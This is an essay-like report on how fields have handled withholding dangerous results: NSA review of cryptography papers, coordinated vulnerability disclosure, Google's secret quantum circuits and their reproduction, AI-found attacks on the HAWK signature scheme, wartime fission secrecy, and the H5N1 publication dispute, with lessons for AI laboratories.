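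The NSA worried most about a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, that nobody submitted to it or that reached a journal's referees before the agency had read it. Its record on grant proposals suggests that even a careful reader might have missed such a paper. The agency had reviewed and approved Rivest's application to the National Science Foundation for the research that led to RSA. According to its internal history, the wording was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". In 1980 it did object to proposals from Rivest and from Leonard Adleman, another of RSA's inventors. It offered to pay for Adleman's work itself, but he feared that it would then classify his results. The foundation funded both men. Adleman's grant required him to report any result that might need classifying and to wait up to 60 days for a decision.

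In 1989 one reader defeated the review system by distributing a paper himself. Ralph Merkle, one of the students who had stood on stage with Hellman, had written the paper at Xerox, on fast encryption in software. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports that Xerox executives said the NSA had asked them not to publish it, while the agency said it had no record of a review. But colleagues had been reading drafts for months, and one of them gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant. When Merkle told him that Xerox would not allow publication, Gilmore posted the paper to a network of more than 8,000 sites. In *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (Gilmore, 1989), he said the agency had threatened to take its business away from Xerox. Xerox denied that pressure had played any part. Merkle wrote to the sites to say that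 he disagreed with what Gilmore had done.

The NSA said that year that it approved about 93% of the papers it received. Inman later recalled that the system lasted a decade and then "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes the review as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent lasting damage to research. Both accounts may be right, since people can stop using a voluntary system that formally remains in place. Wallerstein had pointed out in 1982 that cryptography was unusually easy to review because it had a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and a government agency that understood the work. The field no longer fitted that description once big companies and thousands of programmers were joining it.

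The harm was smaller than the NSA had feared, mostly for reasons other than the review system. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the researchers' ideas spread more slowly than he had expected, because there was no demand for encryption outside governments, and that less foreign traffic was encrypted than the agency had projected. By 2014, after thieves had stolen parts of the design of the F-35 fighter jet, he wished he had asked how soon researchers could get good encryption to American companies. Hellman said he regretted listening to his ego during the dispute instead of trying to understand both sides. His prediction about commercial computers was correct, but researchers who have just made a discovery are poor judges of whether to announce it, because they gain so much from doing so.

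### From secrecy to deadlines

People who find flaws in software have a more practical problem than the NSA did, because somebody can usually repair the flaw. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) describes the two positions from which the present rules grew. Supporters of *no disclosure* held that publishing a flaw shows criminals how to exploit it. Supporters of *full disclosure* wanted to publish everything, so that users could protect themselves and the software's maker would be pushed to fix the flaw.

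Most of the profession settled on *coordinated disclosure*. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maker, who confirms it and writes a patch. If many products share the flaw, a coordinating body such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University can bring their makers together. Everyone involved keeps the details under *embargo*, agreeing not to publish them before a certain date. The maker then releases the patch and the finder publishes the details. The usual deadline is 90 days from the report, and a finder with a strict policy will publish then even if the maker has done nothing. Many finders also wait about 30 days after a patch comes out, to give users time to install it before less skilled attackers read how the flaw works.

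The deadline exists because the maker and its users have different interests. The maker pays for the patch, while users suffer most of the damage from an attack. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, models a body that acts in the public interest and sets how long a flaw stays secret. The length of this period affects the speed and quality of the patch. The maker can put the work off if the period is very long, and may rush out a bad patch or leave users exposed if it is very short.

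Keeping a flaw secret doesn't protect users from attackers who already know about it. The security researcher Tudor Dumitraș and his colleagues used data from 11 million computers to measure 18 attacks that exploited undisclosed flaws. The attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months, with an average of about 10 months. These are minimum figures, since the earliest attacks may have hit computers outside the sample.

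It is harder to show that publishing a flaw makes software vendors patch it faster. Arora, Telang and two co-authors studied this with American records from 2001 to 2003 and shared their data. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed the data. In the raw figures, vendors took longer to patch public flaws than privately reported ones. The blog suggests that finders tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concludes that privately reported flaws took 35% longer to patch, or 63% longer in a revised model.

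However, the published output of the 35% model seems to suggest the opposite. The model estimates the rate at which patches appear, so a positive coefficient means a faster patch. Severity has a positive coefficient, as expected. At average severity, private reporting also has a positive coefficient in 2001 and 2002, and a negative one only in 2003. The model also explains little of the variation in patching times. On this reanalysis, the data are weak evidence for either side, and they are more than twenty years old. The case for deadlines rests mainly on the makers' incentives.

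### When anyone can find the same flaw

An embargo depends on nobody else finding the flaw before it ends. In April 2026, maintainers of open-source software discussed on a security mailing list whether they could still count on this for flaws found with language models. One was tempted to stop keeping such flaws secret, because there were so many of them and so much risk of a leak. Jacob Bachmeyer agreed, arguing that a model will give a similar answer to anyone who asks a similar question, so maintainers should treat whatever it finds as "already publicly known". *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Lang, 2026) adds some evidence from the software company Red Hat, where several independent groups using language models had reported the same flaws while those flaws were still under embargo.

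Lang didn't say how often this happened, and people may be rediscovering mostly the easy flaws. But an embargo's success depends heavily on the rate. Suppose outsiders take two years on average to find a particular flaw, and their chance of finding it is the same every day. The probability that it stays secret through a 90-day embargo is exp(−90/730), or 88%. If language models cut the average to 30 days, the probability falls to exp(−90/30), or 5%. These averages are invented, but they show how faster rediscovery could make a usually effective embargo fail nearly every time.

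By the same arithmetic, a seven-day embargo would still hold 79% of the time if rediscovery took 30 days on average. A company with its own security staff may be able to write a patch in a week, but many volunteers can't, as the unfixed reports from Project Glasswing showed. Treating a flaw as public would at least let maintainers ask anyone for help and spare them the work of coordinating in private. It would also alert attackers who had not found the flaw, so Bachmeyer's rule makes most sense when a fix is nearly ready or the flaw is very easy to find.

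### A proof instead of the circuits

In March 2026 Google tried to warn defenders about an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography without publishing the attack itself. This cryptography protects Bitcoin, most other cryptocurrencies and many other systems. Each user has a private key and a public key. Computing the public key from the private one is easy, but no ordinary computer can do the reverse in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could, using Shor's algorithm. Nobody has built one, but the computing resources the attack requires affect how soon people need to replace this cryptography.

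A year earlier, Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google Quantum AI, had found a way to cut the resources the attack needs about tenfold. He improved the circuit, the sequence of operations the quantum computer performs, for point addition, a step the attack repeats many times. He had published similar improvements before without trouble. Gidney (2026) writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that this time he met objections. He put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within years at between 10% and 50%. If one arrived that soon, some companies, especially hardware makers, would not have replaced their codes in time, and the circuits might help attackers more than defenders.

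Google compromised by publishing the resources the attack would need and keeping the circuits secret. Babbush and Neven, who lead the work at Google, said the company had consulted the US government. One version of the full attack needed fewer than 1,200 *logical qubits* (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 90 million *Toffoli gates*, the operations that largely determine the running time. The other needed fewer than 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. Google estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of earlier estimates, could run either version in a few minutes.

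Readers would normally check such a claim by examining the circuits. Google had another reason to want the claim checked, since unfounded warnings can themselves hurt a currency whose value depends on public confidence. It therefore published a *zero-knowledge proof*, a piece of data that lets anyone verify that a statement is true without learning why. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains the idea with a program that adds two secret numbers and publishes the answer, 5. The proof shows that someone ran the program correctly and got 5, but not whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

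In Google's case, the secret input was the point-addition circuit. The program ran it on 9,024 randomly chosen inputs, checked every answer, and counted the qubits and operations. A circuit that was wrong for one input in a thousand would pass all those tests only about once in 8,000 attempts. So the proof was strong evidence that Google had a working circuit no larger than it claimed, provided the program was sound. The proof did not show when anyone would build the machine. The estimate of 500,000 physical qubits depended on hardware assumptions, which readers had to judge as they would in any other paper.

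The proof hid the order of the operations and the ideas behind them. But it revealed to every competitor that a better circuit existed, how good it was and who had it.

### The forgery and the open copy

On 17 April, about two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that appeared to beat Google's on every measure. The company had produced it using mistakes it found in the program that checked the circuit, without making any advance in quantum computing.

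The program identified each operation by a number and didn't reject numbers outside the permitted range. Trail of Bits carefully chose invalid numbers that made it carry out Toffoli gates without counting them. The program also let an operation use the same qubit as both input and output, which erases information and isn't allowed in a quantum circuit. That made the circuit much easier to design. The resulting circuit used nearly 6 million Toffoli gates, but the program reported none. Google's original software accepted the proof, and nobody could have told from the proof alone that it wasn't real.

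Google corrected the program, and its scientific claims still held. Trail of Bits concluded that a zero-knowledge proof still requires trust, but readers must trust the programmers who wrote the checking software, and the tools they used, rather than quantum computing experts who have studied the circuit. Trail of Bits found the mistakes only because Google had published that software with good documentation, so the open part of the disclosure made the secret part more reliable.

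The secret lasted about two months. On 1 June Gidney reported that André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, had published circuits of almost the same size using the same main ideas. Ivezic (2026) compares the two sets of circuits in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* and notes that Schrottenloher made his paper and code public.

| Point-addition circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
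|---|---|---|
| Google, designed for few qubits (March) | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, designed for few gates (March) | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Trail of Bits' forgery (April) | 1,164 | 0 reported |
| Schrottenloher, designed for few qubits (June) | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, designed for few gates (June) | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Gidney congratulated him and was not surprised. The step of point addition that takes the most computation is a multiplication, and Gidney's team had already published a more efficient way to multiply in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. Anyone who read both papers could connect them, and the team had not expected the secret to last the year. Results in this field share so many parts that hiding one result means hiding others, and some of those parts had already been published when the objections came.

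Gidney also gave three reasons why he would expect such proofs to fail even without that earlier paper. First, announcing a secret attracts people to it, and quantum computing is such a small field that wide publicity could multiply the number working on a problem by a hundred. Google's paper, for example, led directly to a public contest to design better point-addition circuits. Second, knowing that a solution exists can be much of the help a researcher needs to find it. Third, violent criminals or hostile governments can learn from the proof whom to threaten. He concluded, "We should just publish openly."

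He had wanted to publish from the start, but his verdict should be taken seriously because he also designed the circuits and willingly agreed to the experiment. But the test was not entirely fair, because the earlier paper had revealed the main idea. A proof might protect a discovery for longer if the discovery's ingredients were new, or if only a few groups had the equipment to repeat the work.

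Even if the proof had worked perfectly, the two months of secrecy would probably have achieved little, because no attacker had a machine that could run the circuits. To stop an attack, the secrecy would have had to last until such a machine existed. Google itself treats that as a matter of years, and its own deadline for replacing its vulnerable codes is 2029. The useful part of the announcement was the warning that the attack now needed fewer resources, and an ordinary paper would have given the same warning. At best, the proof let Google issue the warning sooner by avoiding a longer argument about publication.

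Withholding the circuits also had a drawback because, as Trail of Bits points out, other researchers can't improve on a method they can't see. An embargo on a software flaw has the same drawback only until it ends, whereas Google had announced no date for publishing its circuits.

### The attack on HAWK

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages, that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found. HAWK was a candidate in a public contest run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards body, to choose signature methods that can withstand quantum computers. Experts had examined it for two years, over two rounds of the contest. The model took about 60 hours and $100,000 worth of computing to find the attack, working with a researcher who did not specialize in that kind of cryptography.

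The attack roughly halves HAWK's effective key strength. For HAWK-512, one of the versions meant for real use, *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that recovering a key takes at most 2^108 operations, down from 2^150, by the measure HAWK's designers used. That is about four trillion times less work, but still far more than any computer can do. The attack did succeed within hours against a deliberately weak version that the designers had offered as a challenge.

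Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and they helped check the result. It also gave advance copies to the US government and companies. On 28 July it published a full paper with working code, and one of the researchers announced the result on NIST's public mailing list the same day. Anthropic had been withholding details of thousands of software flaws since April, but no product used HAWK, so nobody could have misused this attack. NIST runs its contests in public so that people will find such weaknesses before anyone depends on the method.

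An anonymous paper dated 17 July, eleven days before Anthropic's announcement, described a different and weaker attack on HAWK. Hengyi Luo later identified himself on the mailing list as its author and said that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had produced the attack with little human guidance. Within weeks of each other, two companies' models had found weaknesses in HAWK that experts had missed for two years. NIST had recently asked researchers to look harder at the part of HAWK's mathematics that Anthropic's attack exploits, which probably helps explain the coincidence. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that Anthropic's attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics and mostly applied known tools more thoroughly. If so, any group with a comparable model could have found it.

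Green thinks checking is now the bottleneck for this kind of result. Anyone can test the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers a key. On the same day, Anthropic published an improved attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data. That attack is too slow to run, so people have to check it on paper. The model took about a week to devise it, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking it. A private period before publication can give researchers time for such checks, even when there is nobody to protect.

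Anthropic left open what researchers should do if a model finds a serious weakness in a cryptographic scheme that people already use. Coordinated disclosure would work badly in this case, because a flaw in the mathematics affects every correct implementation, and the only remedy is to change the scheme's parameters or replace it. Most organisations need years to do this, and some hardware can't be changed at all. Under a 90-day deadline, the attack would become public long before most users could respond. An embargo of several years would suit them better, but the second attack on HAWK suggests it would probably not hold.

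### How long the secrets lasted

| What someone withheld | How long it stayed secret | What the delay achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Davida's device (1978) | About two months under the order | Nothing visible, apart from publicity for the dispute |
| Merkle's paper (1989) | Until one reader heard that Xerox would not publish it | Nothing |
| A typical software flaw | Up to about 90 days, if nobody else finds it | A patch, for users who install it |
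| Google's circuits (2026) | About two months | No known protection |
| Anthropic's attack on HAWK (2026) | One to two months | Time for the designers to check it |

A list like this leaves out the secrets that stayed secret. If the NSA persuaded some authors in the 1980s to drop a paper, and nobody like Gilmore had a copy, outsiders may never have heard of it. The agency's 93% approval rate implies that it objected to some papers, and nobody has published a full account of what became of them. Still, the known cases involve capable, well-funded organisations that wanted to keep their secrets, and when results leaked or others reproduced them, it happened quickly.

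The delays that achieved something were at most about a month longer than Google's, so length alone doesn't explain the difference in results. A software maker with a 90-day deadline knows what it has to do and can usually finish in time. HAWK's designers also had a definite task, checking one attack. During Google's two-month delay, cryptocurrency owners could do nothing that they couldn't have done with the circuits public, and they didn't have nearly enough time to replace their codes.

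An AI laboratory that delays a paper or a model is often closer to Google's position, because many of the weaknesses that AI can exploit can't be fixed quickly. It also has rivals who read the same literature and use similar models. It can reasonably count on a few months of secrecy, and should decide before the delay begins who will use that time and what they can finish.

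## Did it work when physicists and virologists held back results?

In 1939, several physicists tried to stop the publication of research on nuclear fission because they feared that Nazi Germany would use it to build a bomb. They failed, but in 1940 American physicists kept such work out of American journals. In 2011, an American advisory board asked two teams of virologists to leave details out of their papers on bird flu, but both teams published in full the next year.

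### Szilard's appeal

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that a uranium nucleus can split in two when it absorbs a neutron, a process called fission. If each split releases more than one new neutron, those neutrons can split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction could power a reactor or, if fast enough, a bomb.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that by 1935 he was proposing that physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. His British colleagues thought the reaction wouldn't work and that secrecy was alien to science. In January 1939 he tried again with Enrico Fermi at Columbia University, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi wanted to play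 down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume it would happen and prepare for it.

On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing on fission, and said he would cable if they agreed to. Two days later, Fermi also wrote to Paris about fission but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, so in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

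Two groups at Columbia had both just found that uranium releases neutrons when it splits. Szilard, who led one of them, later recalled thinking "the world was headed for grief", according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history. The groups sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then argued for delaying publication. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to abide by the majority.

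On 31 March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a more definite plan to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was clear they could do no harm. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

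Joliot-Curie replied that the plan was reasonable but came too late, and then said he would publish. Weart found several reasons for this decision. The French team believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees. It also needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. And it had seen an American news report suggesting that a group in Washington had already announced the crucial result. The report was wrong, because the Washington group had found a different kind of neutron, too scarce to sustain a chain reaction. That group had also promised to cooperate with Szilard.

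The French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5) appeared on 22 April and persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government.

Weart thinks the plan came "within an inch of success". That may overstate it, because fission was already public and the Germans had discovered it. But the French wrongly thought that laboratories everywhere were looking for these neutrons, when only Columbia was running a similar experiment. If the groups in Paris and New York had both withheld their results, they might have gained some months.

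### A committee that kept the dates

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war began in September 1939, but Americans mostly continued. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his doctoral thesis. He also suggested a fund to compensate young physicists, who would be giving up publications before they had established their reputations. In April 1940 an admiral at a meeting of the government's uranium committee suggested that the physicists censor themselves, but the government would do nothing itself.

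That spring, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, took up the idea through the National Research Council. The official American history of the bomb, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, describes the procedure. Journal editors who were unsure about a paper on uranium sent a copy to Breit. He usually sent it to a subcommittee of five other scientists, including Fermi's superior at Columbia, George Pegram, and then told the editor whether to print it. Sensitive papers still went to a limited number of people working on the subject. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

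One important result was published before this system was working. In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a short paper predicting that ordinary uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which offered the easiest route to a bomb. Turner agreed to delay the paper. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter in which Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, reported the first step of the same process. They had not seen how their work on new elements related to fission, which they would have learned from Turner's paper if it had not been kept secret.

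Protests from scientists as far away as Britain helped Breit, as did the German advance through France. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure. Within a few weeks, American journals had stopped printing sensitive work on fission.

The promise about dates was kept in at least one prominent case. According to karvind's *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld*, the *Physical Review* received a paper in January 1941 announcing the discovery of plutonium and printed it with that date in 1946, several months after a plutonium bomb destroyed Nagasaki. Glenn Seaborg, who co-wrote the paper, shared a Nobel Prize with McMillan in 1951.

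*The Smyth Report* calls the arrangement very successful and notes that it was entirely voluntary. But the task was easier than that suggests, because most American physicists soon went into war work and the number of papers for the committee to consider fell almost to nothing. In practice, the committee had to hold back the field's results for only a year or two.

### Did the silence mislead Germany?

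The best-known claim that the secrecy worked concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, is one candidate, and heavy water, which is much scarcer, is another. In the spring of 1940, Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's absorption and found that it absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but he gave way after Pegram asked him too.

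In January 1941, Walther Bothe in Heidelberg tested German graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project chose heavy water instead and never got enough of it. Weart wrote that if the American figure for graphite's neutron absorption had been public, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed". *Piles of piles* (2020) likewise attributes the German decision to an error by Bothe.

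Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) disagree in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They translated the German reports and recalculated the measurements with modern data. Neutron absorption is measured here in millibarns, and a higher number means the material absorbs more neutrons.

| Material | Figure at the time | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| German graphite, tested by Bothe | 9.2 | 7.7 |
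| American graphite made for the first reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | 3.0 (Fermi, 1940), 7.5 (Bothe, 1941) | 3.2 |

Bothe's result was about a fifth too high, but his graphite really was much worse than the American kind, mainly because it contained more boron. A colleague, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron within months. A German army review in February 1942 noted the impurity but still rejected graphite, on the grounds that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Germany had lost its supply of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of coke of every kind. The Americans solved the problem with unusually clean coke from Pennsylvania and the highest priority in war production.

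If Fermi's figure had been published, German physicists might have suspected a problem with their graphite sample a little sooner, but publication wouldn't have given them better coke. Historians disagree about whether Germany could have used graphite. A Siemens manager told Werner Heisenberg in 1947 that the company could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940. In 1980, a former student of Bothe's calculated that even the graphite Bothe tested would have worked in a larger reactor. Park and colleagues consider that reactor too large to be practical, while others take the calculation as evidence that the Germans could realistically have chosen graphite.

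The letter that slipped through in June 1940 reached Berlin that summer and pointed physicists there towards plutonium, but they did hardly anything with it. The German project employed fewer than a hundred people and cost about a thousandth as much as the American one. Since the Germans made so little use of the letter, I'd be surprised if the withheld result would have transformed their programme.

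The secrecy may also have misled Britain, an ally. British physicists favoured heavy water, following the French scientists who had escaped to England, and they too thought carbon was an unlikely choice.

### What Flerov noticed

In 1940 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. In early 1942, while serving in the air force near Voronezh, he went to the city's university library to see how foreign scientists had responded to his discovery. He found no responses, and he saw that the leading American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

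The Soviet government restarted its uranium research that autumn. Flerov's letter was probably not the main reason, since Soviet spies had been reporting on the British bomb project since 1941. But he had reached the right conclusion using only the journals in a library.

His method only works for a reader who knows the field well enough to notice what is missing. Breit's committee let harmless papers through, but this could not hide that a whole subject and most of its famous researchers had disappeared. Google had the reverse problem with its quantum circuits, because its proof revealed that a secret existed. To avoid both problems, researchers would have to withhold a few results quietly while continuing to publish others on the same subject.

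### Two papers on bird flu

By 2011, the bird influenza virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread from one person to another. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted to know whether that could change. Each team produced an altered virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had submitted his to *Nature*.

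The American government, which had paid for much of the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. In December the board unanimously recommended that the journals print the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Officials would give those details to scientists and health agencies that needed them. The board could only advise, but the journals agreed to wait.

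In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, which ended up lasting about a year. The pause applied to new experiments, not to the publication of the two papers.

In February, a group of mostly influenza experts met at the World Health Organization and favoured publishing everything after a delay. Supporters argued that health agencies needed to know which changes to look for in wild viruses. Opponents doubted that anyone was monitoring birds and farms closely enough to use the information. Nobody had found a workable way to give the details only to approved people, partly because of export laws and rules on public access to government documents.

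The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions, which made it clearer that Fouchier's virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. This time the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, a member who objected, complained afterwards that the organisers had designed the meeting to produce that outcome. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before he sent his final version to *Science*. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June.

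No known attack has drawn on either paper, but the board could still have been right in December, because it worried about what someone might do with the methods over decades. The dispute also shows how little a board can do at the end of a project. By the time this board saw the papers, the viruses existed, the main result was public and several people had read the methods.

### From the paper to the grant

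American rules have since moved towards making decisions before the government pays for an experiment. On the day the board met in March 2012, the government issued a policy requiring its agencies to review research of this kind, and in 2014 it gave universities similar duties. In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, it stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of individual proposals.

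A May 2024 policy combining the separate rules for dual-use research and enhanced pathogens was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal funding for work that might count as dangerous *gain-of-function* research, which makes a biological agent more harmful. The office missed its deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the government, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

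The replacement policy, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (United States Government, 2026). The ban covers projects that have a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or changing which species it infects, and that could seriously harm society. The 2011 experiments would almost certainly have fallen under the ban. Projects that only might produce such an outcome need a recommendation from a single independent review body, which should normally decide within 90 days. Researchers who fail to report dangerous work can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

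Its demands on publication are much weaker. It suggests that journals consider extra review for such papers, and it asks authors to describe their precautions if a journal requests this. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. A team can therefore design a new biological agent on a computer without falling under the ban, which applies only when a proposal includes making the agent.

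SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who wanted stricter rules fear the wording is too vague. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long supported tighter oversight, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict, according to the Chinese site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). In a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy defines the research broadly and that shutting it down would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

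The July policy formally replaced the earlier rules immediately, but agencies must write guidance before they can apply it. The policy sets the deadline at 120 days in one place and 180 in another, so the guidance is due in either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH has already flagged stay on hold until its own requirements are in place.

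### Where AI resembles these cases

| | Fission, spring 1939 | Fission in America, from June 1940 | H5N1, 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to cooperate | A few laboratories in four countries | American editors and uranium researchers | Two teams and two journals |
| View of the danger | Fermi, Bohr and the French thought a bomb unlikely or distant | Most accepted the need for caution | Experts disagreed, and the board changed its advice |
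| War | Widely expected | Under way in Europe | None |
| Credit for authors | Offered by cable | Original dates recorded | Ordinary publication |
| Already public | Fission, and soon the release of neutrons | Those results and the first step to plutonium | The main finding |
| Outcome | Publication within weeks | Secrecy until after the war | Full publication within about six months |

The number of people involved doesn't explain these outcomes, since the virus dispute involved only two papers. In 1940, physicists agreed on whom they were keeping results from, and the fall of France made the danger hard to dismiss. AI researchers have no such agreement. An American laboratory may fear criminals, foreign governments or competitors, and would need to withhold different things to guard against each.

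Breit's committee could also intervene easily because nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal. AI researchers, by contrast, can post a paper to arXiv before any referee reads it. A similar committee might work among the few companies that train the most capable models, but it would not cover university groups and foreign developers outside the agreement.

Protecting credit is easier to copy. A researcher could publish a hash of a withheld paper, as Anthropic does with software flaws. The hash wouldn't reveal the method, but she could use it later to prove what she had written and when. It wouldn't give a young researcher citations or a publication to show an employer in the meantime, so Szilard's suggestion of compensation still makes sense. It also wouldn't persuade a company to publish a paper it is withholding to protect its business.

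AI teams that publish because they assume a rival is about to could be making the same mistake the French made about their competitors, though they often have better grounds for the assumption than the French did. Two companies' models found attacks on HAWK within weeks of each other, and an outside researcher reproduced Google's quantum circuits in only about two months.

Fission is a poor guide to the release of model weights. A country that knew plutonium could fuel a bomb still needed years of industrial work to build one, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights already has the finished product. A paper on how to train a leading model is closer to the fission papers, because a reader still needs a great deal of hardware. Secrecy also didn't prevent the bomb, since the physicists kept working and their own government used the weapon. An AI laboratory that stops publishing may similarly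 keep a capability from others while continuing to develop it.

The virus dispute has a closer parallel in hosted AI models. The board's plan to share details with approved people failed largely because no system existed for doing so, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since built such systems for their models. American virus policy now focuses on which experiments may be run, which neither company's system decides. That policy works mainly through grants, and the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop privately funded work. A policy that relied on grants would not reach most leading AI research, because it is privately funded.

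## How did genetics and medicine change their research norms?

Geneticists and medical researchers have changed their norms several times without hiding any findings. In the 1970s, biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments and later ran them under safety rules. In the 1990s, genome laboratories began publishing data within a day of producing it. In 2005, leading medical journals stopped accepting new trials that hadn't been registered in advance. Since 2024, biologists have been trying to agree never to build mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those found in natural life.

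### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species to make *recombinant DNA*. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and the laboratory gave up that step. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces a 1973 conference on such hazards to Mertz's plan. Another of Berg's students, John Morrow, then worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to copy animal DNA in bacteria, which added to the excitement and the fear.

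According to *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the debate, biologists at another meeting in 1973 decided to make their concerns public. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes both kinds. One would put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into *plasmids*, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself.

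The signatories couldn't enforce the pause, but no laboratory is known to have broken it. It lasted only about seven months and applied to the signatories and their competitors alike, so a team that complied had little reason to fear falling behind.

### Asilomar's graded rules

From 24 to 27 February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They ended the general pause and agreed on precautions that increased with an experiment's estimated risk. The safest work needed little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench. The riskiest permitted work needed an isolated laboratory with airlocks and low air pressure, so that air would leak in rather than out. Many experiments also required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, remained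 off limits.

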